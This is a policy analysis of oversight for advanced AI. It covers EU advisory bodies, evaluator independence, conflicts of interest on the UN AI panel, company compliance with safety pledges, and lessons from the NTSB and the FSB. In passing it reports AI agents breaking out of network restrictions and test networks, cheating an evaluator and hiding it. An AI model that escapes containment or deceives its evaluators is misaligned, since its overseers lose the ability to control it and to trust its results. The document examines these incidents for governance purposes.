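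The subjects were sensible. AI companions suit the Forum particularly well, because a children's charity may know more than any engineer about what happens when a lonely teenager talks to a chatbot every night. But the AI Office chose the subjects. The Forum can discuss others, and its members can always publish under their own names, but the Act provides for its formal opinions only when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them.

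Under Articles 40 and 41 of the Act, the Commission must consult the Forum when it requests technical standards from the European standards bodies and when it drafts its own common specifications because suitable standards are missing. Even then, nobody has to respond to the Forum's advice or explain why they ignored it.

ECNL asked in July whether the Commission would treat the Forum as "box-ticking". One meeting on companions and agents is too little evidence to answer that, and a better test will be whether the AI Office ever consults the Forum on a subject where it expects the Forum to disagree with it.

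### Other ways in

The AI Office also gets advice outside the Forum, often from smaller groups with a narrower task.

| Channel | Who takes part | Subject | What happens to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Forum | 174 appointed members and five permanent ones | What the Commission or the AI Board asks about | Nobody has to reply |
| Public hearings of the Scientific Panel | People who agree to give evidence | The Panel's current tasks | The secretariat publishes the participants and conclusions |
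| Expert Forum on Frontier AI | More than 100 experts | How Europe can build advanced AI or secure access to it | The AI Office has promised to rank the recommendations and work on carrying them out |
| Workshop on external evaluators, July 2026 | 19 organisations | How to score evaluators | The AI Office replied in writing |
| Workshop on embedded evaluations, January 2027 | People with selected proposals | Evaluators who work inside a developer | A document combining the proposals will guide the discussion |
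| Paid contracts | METR, EquiStamp, Epoch AI | Loss of control and misuse | Officials get tools and support for their own work |

The Expert Forum on Frontier AI is an awkward comparison for the Advisory Forum. The Expert Forum first met in April 2026, the month ECNL wrote its letter. Its members came from European developers, industry, investors, research, academia and think tanks, alongside national governments and the Commission, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026). The AI Office published their findings in July and promised public updates on what it does with them.

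The experts called computing infrastructure and energy the most urgent priorities for the next two years. They also wanted fewer barriers to investment, and legal certainty about using copyrighted and personal data for training. The last point affects authors and people whose data developers collect, yet neither group appears in the Commission's description of the members. The choice of members is understandable because the Expert Forum exists to make Europe more competitive, but it means that the advice with a promise of action attached comes mostly from people who want to build or buy more AI.

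The Scientific Panel could hold hearings to include people who are not members, since witnesses do not need a seat or a two-year commitment. At a public hearing, a critic could respond to a provider's evidence. The Panel cannot make a provider attend, but some may come to avoid the embarrassment of being publicly absent.

### How a workshop became a standard

The July workshop on external evaluators is the clearest example of how outside advice can become something providers must take into account. The Code of Practice calls for external evaluators to be qualified and independent, but those terms mean little until someone decides how to measure them.

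The AI Office wrote a proposal for scoring evaluators and invited organisations to apply to discuss it. It chose 20, partly for their experience in testing general-purpose models, and 19 took part on 15 July. Under the proposal, a good evaluator knows the subject, such as biology or network security, and has the skills to test a model for risks in that area. The proposal also requires that the model's provider have no managerial, financial or operational influence over the evaluator.

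Participants suggested clearer wording and criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The AI Office answered some points at the meeting and the rest in a report it published on 21 October. The European Commission describes the report as the Office's current view, which may change as methods develop.

Five weeks later, the AI Office built on it in its invitation to the January workshop, asking what an evaluator who works inside a company would need "in addition to the baseline qualification criteria" from July. No legislature voted on these criteria, and they are not binding. However, the Office also judges whether providers comply with the Act, so a provider that hires an evaluator with a poor score can expect questions from the Office.

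Some of the organisations that helped to write the test will presumably be assessed under it. An evaluator that earns most of its money from developers would want a lenient rule on financial independence, while one funded by donations would want a strict rule that puts its competitors at a disadvantage. The Office could hardly have avoided these conflicts of interest, since people who have never tested a model would have had little to contribute. It at least gave others a chance to object by publishing its answers.

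Financial independence is the easier kind to measure. EU law on auditors offers a precedent. An auditor that receives more than 15% of its fees from one listed company or bank for three years in a row has to disclose this to the client's audit committee and discuss safeguards. An AI evaluator that gets €1 million of its €4 million income from one provider would be at 25%. Many evaluators are so small that a single large contract would put them above 15%.

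How strictly the AI Office defines a qualified evaluator matters because the Code excuses providers that cannot find one. If only three organisations in the world meet the requirements, and all three are busy, a rule meant to make evaluation more independent will reduce the number of independent evaluations.

### Evaluators who move in

The January workshop deals with embedded evaluations, in which an outside evaluator gets roughly an employee's access to the developer's models, systems, staff and documents for weeks or months instead of a few days. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether this access should include training data, records of earlier incidents, and models that the company uses only internally.

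An evaluator with this access could learn things that no ordinary test reveals. In the hospital case, the engineers might tell them that an earlier version broke into a test network nobody had told it to touch. The evaluator could also watch how the company reacted.

The same closeness threatens their independence. Evaluators who have worked beside a company's staff for six months will find it harder to write that those staff were careless, particularly if they would like to work there one day. The AI Office has therefore listed two safeguards for possible discussion. Cooling-off periods would make evaluators wait before moving between the two sides, and rotation would replace individual evaluators after a while. Auditors already follow such rules. In the EU, the partner in charge of auditing a listed company has to step aside after seven years at most and stay away from that audit for three.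 Seven years would be far too long for AI, because the industry may look different after two.

Publication will probably be harder to agree on. The Office asks what evaluators may publish, on what grounds a provider can delay or black out passages, and whether readers should be told if the missing material affects the report's conclusions. Telling them would reveal none of the provider's secrets, and would stop providers from making an unfavourable report look harmless by deleting passages.

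### Hired experts

The Commission also buys expertise. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* reports that the Commission awarded contracts in late 2025 to METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that studies whether AI could cause catastrophic harm, and EquiStamp, an American company that looks for ways to misuse models. They are building tools to help officials judge how risky powerful models are. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks progress in AI, has a contract to support the Commission's work on loss of control.

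A contract has advantages over a seat on a forum. The Commission can specify what it wants, set a deadline and refuse to pay for poor work. The contractor has a clear duty to the Commission throughout the job.

According to The Irish Times, METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, all of which the Commission supervises. METR has said that developers don't pay it for evaluations, though some have given it free access to models and computing credits. Access may matter more to an evaluator than money, because it can't do its work without access. A developer that disliked METR's advice to the Commission could respond slowly to its next request for access.

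### The rules for Scientific Panel members

The rules are strictest for members of the Scientific Panel, who can vote on a qualified alert. Article 68 of the AI Act requires them to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The implementing regulation bars them from any job or contract with a provider that could affect their independence. Members may not take instructions from anyone, they must declare their interests publicly, and the Commission can dismiss them.

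The European Commission publishes the declarations with the members' biographies. Members who are not academics work for organisations linked to the public sector, independent research bodies or civil society, so the Panel formally has no industry members.

Who is excluded depends mostly on how the Commission interprets "could affect". A professor who once received €500 for a lecture at Google had a contract with a provider, but it would be unreasonable to exclude her for it. The case for excluding a professor who consults for Google every Friday is stronger. The Commission has to draw the line between these cases, and two kinds of member make this hard.

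The first is an evaluator whose clients are developers. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the 60 members, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. This is public knowledge and does not mean he broke any rule. A member in this position may have no personal contract with a provider, but their employer does, and the employer could lose its next contract if the Panel issued an alert about a client. But excluding all such members would deprive the Commission of some of the few outsiders who have examined frontier models before release. It would be better for them to stay on the Panel and stand aside when it discusses a client.

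A researcher whose donor owns shares in an AI company is a harder case to resolve. Suppose a donor has $500 million in shares of one provider and gives $2 million a year to the institute where a Panel member works. If an alert reduced the value of the shares by 1%, the donor would lose $5 million, more than two years of grants. But the donor is not a provider, so the ban on jobs and contracts does not apply. A declaration that names the institute may not reveal the problem either, because a reader would have to look up who funds the institute and then what those people own.

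The donors' influence is also weaker than one might expect from the size of their donations. The researcher may not know what the donor owns, and the donor may fund AI safety because they are worried about the companies they invested in. Advisory bodies could reasonably ask members to declare their institute's largest donors, but a rule against donors who invest in AI companies would exclude much of the field.

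### The UN panel and its funders

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has looser rules. The UN's *FAQ* states that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, but it does not bar them from working for an AI company, and several do. According to the *Panel Members* page, Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce.

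One argument for appointing company researchers to the panel is that the UN wanted members from every region, and in some countries companies do much of the best research. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a member from Ethiopia, leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

Doubts about conflicts of interest began when the panel's members were appointed. According to the UN's record of the General Assembly debate, Ukraine's representative objected to the expert nominated by Russia because of his reported links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. The panel had no detailed procedure for such objections. The Council on Foreign Relations explains that governments could not agree on one and left it out of the founding resolution, whereas in the climate panel they decide the conflict-of-interest policy together.

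A week after the panel's first report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden asked how anyone could check the panel's independence. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), they pointed out that the report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, and that there were no declarations of individual members' interests. They added that this was not evidence of capture.

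The dispute sharpened on 25 September, four days after the panel's brief on the OpenAI incident. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an article in the British newspaper Byline Times, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. According to the headline, which named OpenAI and Anthropic, the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. An acknowledged conflict means that someone's interests could affect their judgement, but it does not show that they did.

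The public could not compare the claims with the members' own declarations because the UN had not published any. In late September its page on the members still contained only short biographies. The UN may be right that members disclose their interests, but the public has no way to use the disclosures.

At least one tie of this kind is public. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer kinds of AI. When it started in 2025, its donors included the investor Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first large funding round four years earlier. This resembles the example of the donor with shares and is about as hard to interpret. The panel's September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes how OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions, cheated an evaluator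 and tried to hide it. This reflects badly on the industry, but a suspicious reader could reply that it harms Anthropic's main rival, so the content alone cannot show whether the tie influenced the brief.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) saw a subtler bias in the brief. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they argued in October that it treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about models, and so pointed to alignment research as the remedy rather than making the company pay for the damage. This charge is somewhat overstated, because the brief discusses liability and attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices". But the brief does emphasise alignment, probably more because of what the panel's leading members study than because of who pays them. The July critics explained the report's focus on frontier AI the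 same way. A declaration of interests would not reveal this kind of bias, but the critics' proposal that the panel explain how it selects and ranks its topics would do more.

### How strict the rules should be

Experts without awkward connections are hard to find, even though the UN had far more applicants than seats. Most AI researchers have never tested a frontier model, and those who have often serve on several advisory bodies. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, leads the International AI Safety Report, helped to write the EU's Code and sits on the EU's Scientific Panel. Critics have connections too. Virginia Dignum, who co-wrote both articles about the UN panel, belonged to the UN body that recommended creating it, and the magazine that published the articles has received money from the Omidyar Network. The July article discloses both facts.

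United Nations University (2025) recommended that scientific bodies draw on the private sector's knowledge while avoiding conflicts of interest, which is hard to do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that an expert committee draft the UN panel's annual report, and that a separate advisory council could review it and add footnotes. The proposal was meant to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy, but the same separation could also help advisory bodies use companies' knowledge while limiting conflicts of interest.

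The EU has done something similar by putting companies in the Advisory Forum and keeping them off the Scientific Panel. I think this is the right division. A Meta engineer who explains to the Panel how Meta tests its models is useful, and everyone knows where the engineer works. But that engineer should not vote on an alert about Meta or Google.

Publishing declarations of interests takes little effort, and other bodies handle declarations in different ways. The European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' interests, according to the July article by Tucker and colleagues. The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings. The climate panel keeps individual declarations confidential but has a standing committee to examine them. The UN's AI panel could adopt the European agency's model without losing members, except perhaps any who are unwilling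 to disclose their interests.

When members of the EU's Scientific Panel stand aside because of ties to a provider, an alert about that provider becomes harder to send, because it needs 31 votes however many members take part. If ten members do not vote, the alert needs 31 of the remaining 50, or 62%. The largest developers have ties to the most experts, so alerts about them would be the hardest to send if members honestly stood aside. The Commission could remove this effect by amending the Regulation to require a majority only of the members who are free to vote.

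## How often recommendations are followed, and what a duty to reply adds

Regulators and companies can ignore even a well-informed and independent adviser. Estimates of how often they do so depend a good deal on the counting method.

### What an acceptance rate leaves out

Suppose an advisory body has issued 100 recommendations. The recipients have accepted 60, rejected 15 and not yet decided on the other 25. The body can correctly report an acceptance rate of 80%, counting only the 75 decided recommendations, or 60%, counting all 100. The final rate will be between 60%, if the recipients reject the remaining 25, and 85%, if they accept them all.

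The 80% figure is a good forecast only if the open cases turn out like the closed ones. They often won't, because people agree quickly to easy changes and put off difficult ones.

By asking for less, an adviser can also raise the share of its recommendations that are followed. The provider of the hospital-hacking model would agree at once to a recommendation to "continue improving its tests". It might well refuse to hold the model back until the model could no longer break into hospitals' systems, but that recommendation, if followed, would be worth more than a dozen of the easier kind.

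In *Assessing the Impact of Parliamentary Oversight Committees* (2013), Meghan Benton and Meg Russell traced what happened to the recommendations of seven British House of Commons committees. The government accepted about 40%. It was more likely to accept calls for small changes, though about a third of the calls for significant changes also succeeded. A committee could therefore raise its acceptance rate by calling only for small changes.

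A further problem is that the company may have planned the change anyway. If it had already decided on 45 of the 60 changes it accepted, the advice produced only

60 − 45 = 15 changes,

and the adviser's real success rate is 15%, whatever its annual report claims. Outsiders rarely see a company's plans. They can check whether a change appears in its documents before the advice came out, or compare it with similar companies that got no advice. Costly changes are better evidence than cheap ones, such as OpenAI's one-day fix to ChatGPT Agent.

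### The White House promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting the weights against theft and sharing information about risks. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether the 16 companies kept these promises.

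They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30, and Apple worst, with four. On protecting model weights the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the company scores it describes fit the lower figure.)

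A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because the researchers counted only what companies had chosen to publish. Just one of the eight promises was about publishing, and a good security team has reasons not to describe its defences.

Some of the high scores are just as hard to interpret. The promise to label AI-generated sound and images had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies that make no such models passed automatically. Every company reported what its models can do, but companies need to do that anyway to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with the body now called CAISI.

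The first seven companies to sign scored 69% on average, and the eight that followed scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices fitted the promises better from the start. If so, much of the score reflects what companies were already doing rather than what signing changed.

These results are two years old. Google and Microsoft have since made testing agreements with CAISI, so at least four of the 16 would probably now get credit for sharing information with the government. But the two highest scorers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are also the companies whose models broke into outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026. Publishing a good account of how it tests its models therefore doesn't guarantee that a developer can contain them.

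### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. Each framework was to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or release the model.

By METR's count, 12 of the 20 companies (60%) had published a framework by the end of 2025, some of them late. xAI published a draft on the eve of the Paris summit and promised the final version within three months, but took six.

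This promise was easy to check, because anyone could see whether a document existed, but that didn't show how good the document was. In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in other industries, and gave them scores from 8% to 35%.

Outsiders can also notice when a company publishes late. Google had promised in Seoul to be open about how it managed risks, but it publicly released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking that promise, which Google denied. If Google had skipped a test without saying so, outsiders could not have protested in the same way.

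### Practice before the EU Code

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies. Because the Code was still a draft, the comparison helps show what companies were doing before anyone could credit the Code for it. For most of the measures, the paper found relevant passages from at least five companies. It did not judge whether any company complied.

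The comparison supports the drafters' case that their demands were realistic, since several companies had already described something similar. But it also makes the Code's effect harder to prove. If a signatory now carries out a measure that its own framework already contained in early 2025, the Code may have changed nothing except to make stopping harder. That still has some value, because companies can drop a voluntary practice when a competitor gets ahead, and a signatory would have to explain such a change to the AI Office.

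### Later grades, and what none of them can see

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade AI companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, got a D or slightly worse. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control models far more capable than today's.

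Companies may also be publishing less. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly assessment led by researchers at Stanford, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The researchers made the criteria stricter between the two editions, so the drop overstates any decline in what companies publish.

| Study | What the researchers examined | Main result | What the result cannot show |
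|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public documents of 16 companies, to the end of 2024 | 53% of indicators met on average | Whether companies did what they described, or more than they described |
| METR's count of frameworks | Whether the 20 Seoul signatories had published one, to the end of 2025 | 12 had | Whether companies follow their frameworks |
| Stelling and colleagues | Public documents of more than a dozen companies, compared with the draft Code | At least five companies had relevant text for most measures | Whether any company complied with the Code |
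| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Public documents and companies' answers to a survey | The best grade was a C+ | Most of what happens inside a company |

All four results depend mostly on what companies say about themselves. To verify conduct, somebody has to rerun the tests, read the internal records or watch the staff at work. Testing institutes do some of this by agreement, and the Commission can demand it, but neither has yet published enough for anyone to calculate what share of their promises AI developers keep.

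### Accident investigators who expect an answer

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and serious railway, road, marine and pipeline accidents. It can demand evidence, but it cannot change a rule or ground a plane. It issues public recommendations, each with a number and a named recipient.

When the transport secretary receives a recommendation, the law requires a written answer within 90 days. The secretary must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give a timetable for any part it will adopt and reasons for rejecting the rest. The public can read these answers.

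The NTSB then decides whether the response is good enough, so a recipient cannot close a recommendation just by announcing that it has dealt with the issue. The NTSB can leave a recommendation open for years, with the response publicly marked "unacceptable".

By its fiftieth anniversary in 2017, the NTSB had issued more than 14,500 recommendations, and it reports that recipients acted favourably on over 80% of them. That figure does not measure how long they took to act. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB called for technology that stops a train automatically when the driver misses a signal. Congress required this only in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it at the end of 2020.

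Companies have no legal duty to answer the NTSB, so its recommendations to them can go unanswered for years. In 2017, after a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the NTSB asked six carmakers to limit automated driving to the roads it was designed for and to get better at checking that drivers were paying attention. Five replied, but Tesla had still not done so 881 days later, when the NTSB's chairman complained about it at a public hearing.

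The NTSB identified the problem with Autopilot's checks on drivers early, but Tesla did not change them until December 2023, when it recalled two million cars. By then the federal road safety regulator, which unlike the NTSB can order recalls, had been investigating for more than two years.

The NTSB also makes it easier for companies to cooperate. Manufacturers and airlines can take part in the factual side of an investigation, because they know the aircraft best, and nobody may use the NTSB's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Admitting a fault to investigators is therefore slightly less legally risky for a company.

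### Governments that review one another

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulation among the world's largest economies. The G20 created it in 2009, after the financial crisis. Its charter creates no legal duties, and its members are the finance ministries, central banks and regulators that would have to carry out its recommendations at home.

Members commit to adopting common standards and to letting other members review their compliance, but they do not have to answer each recommendation by a deadline. The reviewers question a country's officials, compare its rules with the standards and publish a report. A finance ministry that has fallen behind must explain why to people it will negotiate with again next month.

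In 2009 the G20 promised to make derivatives trading safer by the end of 2012, but its members have carried out the reforms unevenly. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, and regulators had not known who owed what to whom. By 2021, 23 of the 24 member jurisdictions required firms to report these trades, which mostly gave regulators information they wanted. Only 13 had rules in force to move trading onto organised platforms, a reform that changed how banks made money.

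A newer plan, to make payments between countries cheaper and faster, has run into the same limit. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) can measure delays in carrying it out but has no means of ending them. In its November 2026 press release, *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary*, the FSB wrote that progress now depends on its members implementing the plan effectively.

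The FSB also advises on AI, but only on its use in finance. In June it proposed 12 "sound practices" for senior managers and asked for comments, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026). A bank could ignore the practices, but its regulator may belong to the FSB and would then know what they say.

### The board that reviewed Microsoft

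The US Cyber Safety Review Board was the closest thing to an accident investigator for software. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and its members were officials and private security experts. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, and nobody had a duty to answer its recommendations.

Its best-known report, from April 2024, examined a 2023 breach at Microsoft. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of 22 organisations, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The board called the breach preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The board's deputy chair worked for Google, one of Microsoft's main competitors, and another member took her place for this review.

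Before publishing its findings, the board helped get a public statement by Microsoft corrected. The company had told the public how the hackers had probably obtained the key, then found no evidence for that account but left it uncorrected for months. It published a correction in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

Sixteen of the report's 25 recommendations applied to Microsoft. That June its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted all of them and was already acting on them. The evidence for what Microsoft did afterwards comes mainly from its own progress reports, because the new administration dismissed all the board's members in January 2025, before the board could check. By then they were investigating how Chinese hackers had got into American phone networks.

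Microsoft had unusually strong reasons to agree. The US government is one of its largest customers, and members of Congress were about to question Smith in public. A small AI developer with no government contracts would have risked less by refusing.

| Body | Duty to reply | Who follows up | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Transportation Safety Board | The transport secretary must answer within 90 days; companies need not | The NTSB, which decides whether a response is acceptable | Favourable action on over 80% of recommendations, sometimes after decades |
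| Financial Stability Board | None in law; members commit to peer review | Other members, in published reviews | On derivatives, 23 of 24 jurisdictions adopted reporting rules and 13 adopted platform trading rules by 2021 |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | None | Nobody, after January 2025 | Microsoft accepted all 16 recommendations that applied to it; no independent check of the results |

### Comply or explain

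A duty to reply requires the recipient of a recommendation to answer it. A comply-or-explain rule goes a little further, because it makes following the recommendation the default and requires a recipient who doesn't follow it to give reasons.

The idea became popular through British company law. In 1992, after several large companies had collapsed, a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury wrote a code on how boards should supervise managers. The London Stock Exchange then required listed companies to state whether they followed the code and to give reasons if they didn't. A family firm could keep an unusual board if it explained why to its shareholders.

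*Corporate governance in the UK* (Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud, 2010) examined 245 companies between 1998 and 2004. More and more of them followed the code, but those that departed from it often gave shareholders standard, uninformative explanations. In related work, Arcot and Bruno found that companies with a genuine reason for departing did particularly well. A strict rule would have forced those companies to adopt an arrangement that suited them less.

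EU banking law applies the same principle to regulators. When the European Banking Authority issues guidelines, each national regulator has two months to state whether it will comply, and must give reasons if it won't. The Authority publishes the names of those that refuse. National authorities now have no deadline for answering the AI Board's recommendations. The Board could use the banking method, but legislators would have to give it the power.

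Providers that have not signed the EU's Code of Practice already face something like a "comply or explain" rule, since they must show how else they meet their duties. But they give these explanations to the Commission, and the public may never see them.

The British stock exchange approach relies on shareholders, who have money at stake and can vote against a board or sell their shares if they find its explanation weak. A patient in a hospital that criminals attack with an AI model can do neither, and may never have heard of the provider. Somebody has to read the provider's explanation on the patient's behalf and be able to reject it, which the AI Office could do.

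Replying also takes time. If a developer received 100 recommendations a year and spent five working days on each answer, it would need 500 working days a year, or more than two full-time employees. That would be a negligible burden for a company with thousands of staff, but a noticeable one for a start-up. An adviser that wants thoughtful answers should therefore send few recommendations and address them to the companies that matter most.

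### Canada's proposal for a Technology Stability Board

In 2026 the Canadian government proposed using one of these models for AI. The idea came up in June, when G7 leaders met the heads of AI companies at Évian in France. Hemmadi (2026) reported that an OpenAI executive said Sam Altman had proposed a forum where countries could agree on standards, and that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had compared it to the FSB. Carney chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018.

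Two of Altman's competitors, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, instead called for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney agreed that the country could lead one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Nobody made a binding commitment.

Carney proposed his own version in September, telling Bloomberg that a technology stability board "along the lines of the Financial Stability Board would make sense" (quoted in The Canadian Press, *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world*, 2026).

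Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). This is more than the FSB does, since the FSB compares countries' rules and does not inspect banks. To evaluate models, the board would need testers, secure computers and access to unreleased products. It would then be closer to an international version of the UK AI Security Institute and, like the institute, would depend on developers' consent unless its members used their national powers on its behalf.

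Solomon raised the idea with his G7 counterparts and with other G20 countries, but the ministers have not said publicly who would belong. Membership would largely determine what the board could do. The FSB includes both the United States and China. A G7 board would leave out China, whose developers make the best models that anyone can download. A G20 board would include China, but its members would find it harder to agree.

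The most detailed text Canada has signed on these matters is a declaration of 9 November, reproduced in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. That would make it much easier to compare models, though each signatory can presumably decide what is sensitive.

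The declaration's first signatories were six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI) and four civil society organisations. The American and British governments, Google, Meta and xAI were not among them, although the declaration remains open. Signing it does not amount to supporting Canada's board.

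The clearest endorsement of the board came in November, in the open letter to EU leaders that also asked the EU to verify what providers declare. Uuk reports that the three organisations behind the letter, along with researchers such as Stuart Russell, asked the EU to back the board. The Commission has shown interest in something similar. In September its president, Ursula von der Leyen, offered to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on evaluating models and on early warning. The Commission also hopes that Donald Trump will be easier to persuade of a global agreement after his party's losses in the midterm elections.

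There is little sign of that yet. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight of AI at the UN in September, while the United States rejected regulation. Trump repeated his opposition after the elections, while China's president was calling for cooperation, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026). Without the United States, the board would have no authority over the country where most of the leading developers are based.

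Other critics worry about companies writing the rules. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, warned against "a few companies in Silicon Valley setting the bar". He was attacking Amodei's request to relax competition law so that developers could work together on safety, not Carney's board. But a board that took its tests and standards from the largest developers would deserve the same criticism. When the companies first made their proposal in June, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argued that governments and civil society should help to set the standards, and that somebody should be able to enforce them.

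Canada has been more definite about its spending than about the board. When reporters asked in September whether the country was leading the effort, Solomon mentioned its domestic legislation and $150 million for Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026). The board still did not exist on 3 December, six months after Évian, when he told reporters that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

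### What would work for AI

The NTSB's record-keeping is its easiest feature to copy. An advisory body needs no power over recipients to number its recommendations, address each one to a specific recipient and publish a list of which are still open. The Scientific Panel and the AI Board could start doing this now for the advice they publish. Like the NTSB, they should also judge for themselves whether a response is adequate, because a provider assessing its own response will usually find it adequate.

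A deadline for replies needs legislation but not a powerful regulator, at least where the recipient is a public authority. Governments already accept such deadlines when replying to accident investigators and banking regulators. If the AI Office had to publish its decision on each qualified alert, even months later and without the confidential parts, outsiders could at least calculate an acceptance rate.

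The step from a reply to a change in conduct is much harder to copy. The NTSB has regulators behind it that can ground an aircraft type or recall a car, and the FSB has its own members, which write the rules for their banks. Both arrangements fit the pyramid of Ayres and Braithwaite. The EU has a regulator of this kind for AI. The United States has no federal equivalent for frontier models, and an American developer could treat a recommendation as Tesla treated the one about Autopilot.

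Shared interest can partly replace a regulator, but only in some industries. After a crash, passengers may avoid an entire type of aircraft, so every airline that flies it wants to know the cause. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because another accident anywhere could have closed them all.

AI developers share that interest to a lesser degree. If criminals used one company's model to attack hospitals, its competitors would gain some of its customers. But the incidents of summer 2026 made legislators more willing to regulate every developer, so all developers have a reason to prevent another incident. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The forum's members are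 also larger and richer, so the gap does not show that membership made them more careful.

Peer review like the Financial Stability Board's could work among governments that have experts to act as reviewers. The British and American AI institutes already test models together and could also review each other's methods and containment, which would have been useful before July 2026. Most other countries do not yet have any such work to review.

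Such a body should also have a statutory basis. The NTSB has operated under eleven presidents since 1967. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no statutory basis, lasted about three years because a department could dismiss its members in a day. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute also lack a statutory basis.

By convention, the British government replies to a Commons committee within two months, so it should respond by mid-January 2027 to the ten gaps in AI oversight that the committee identified in November. It may reject all ten findings, but it will have to give its reasons in public.
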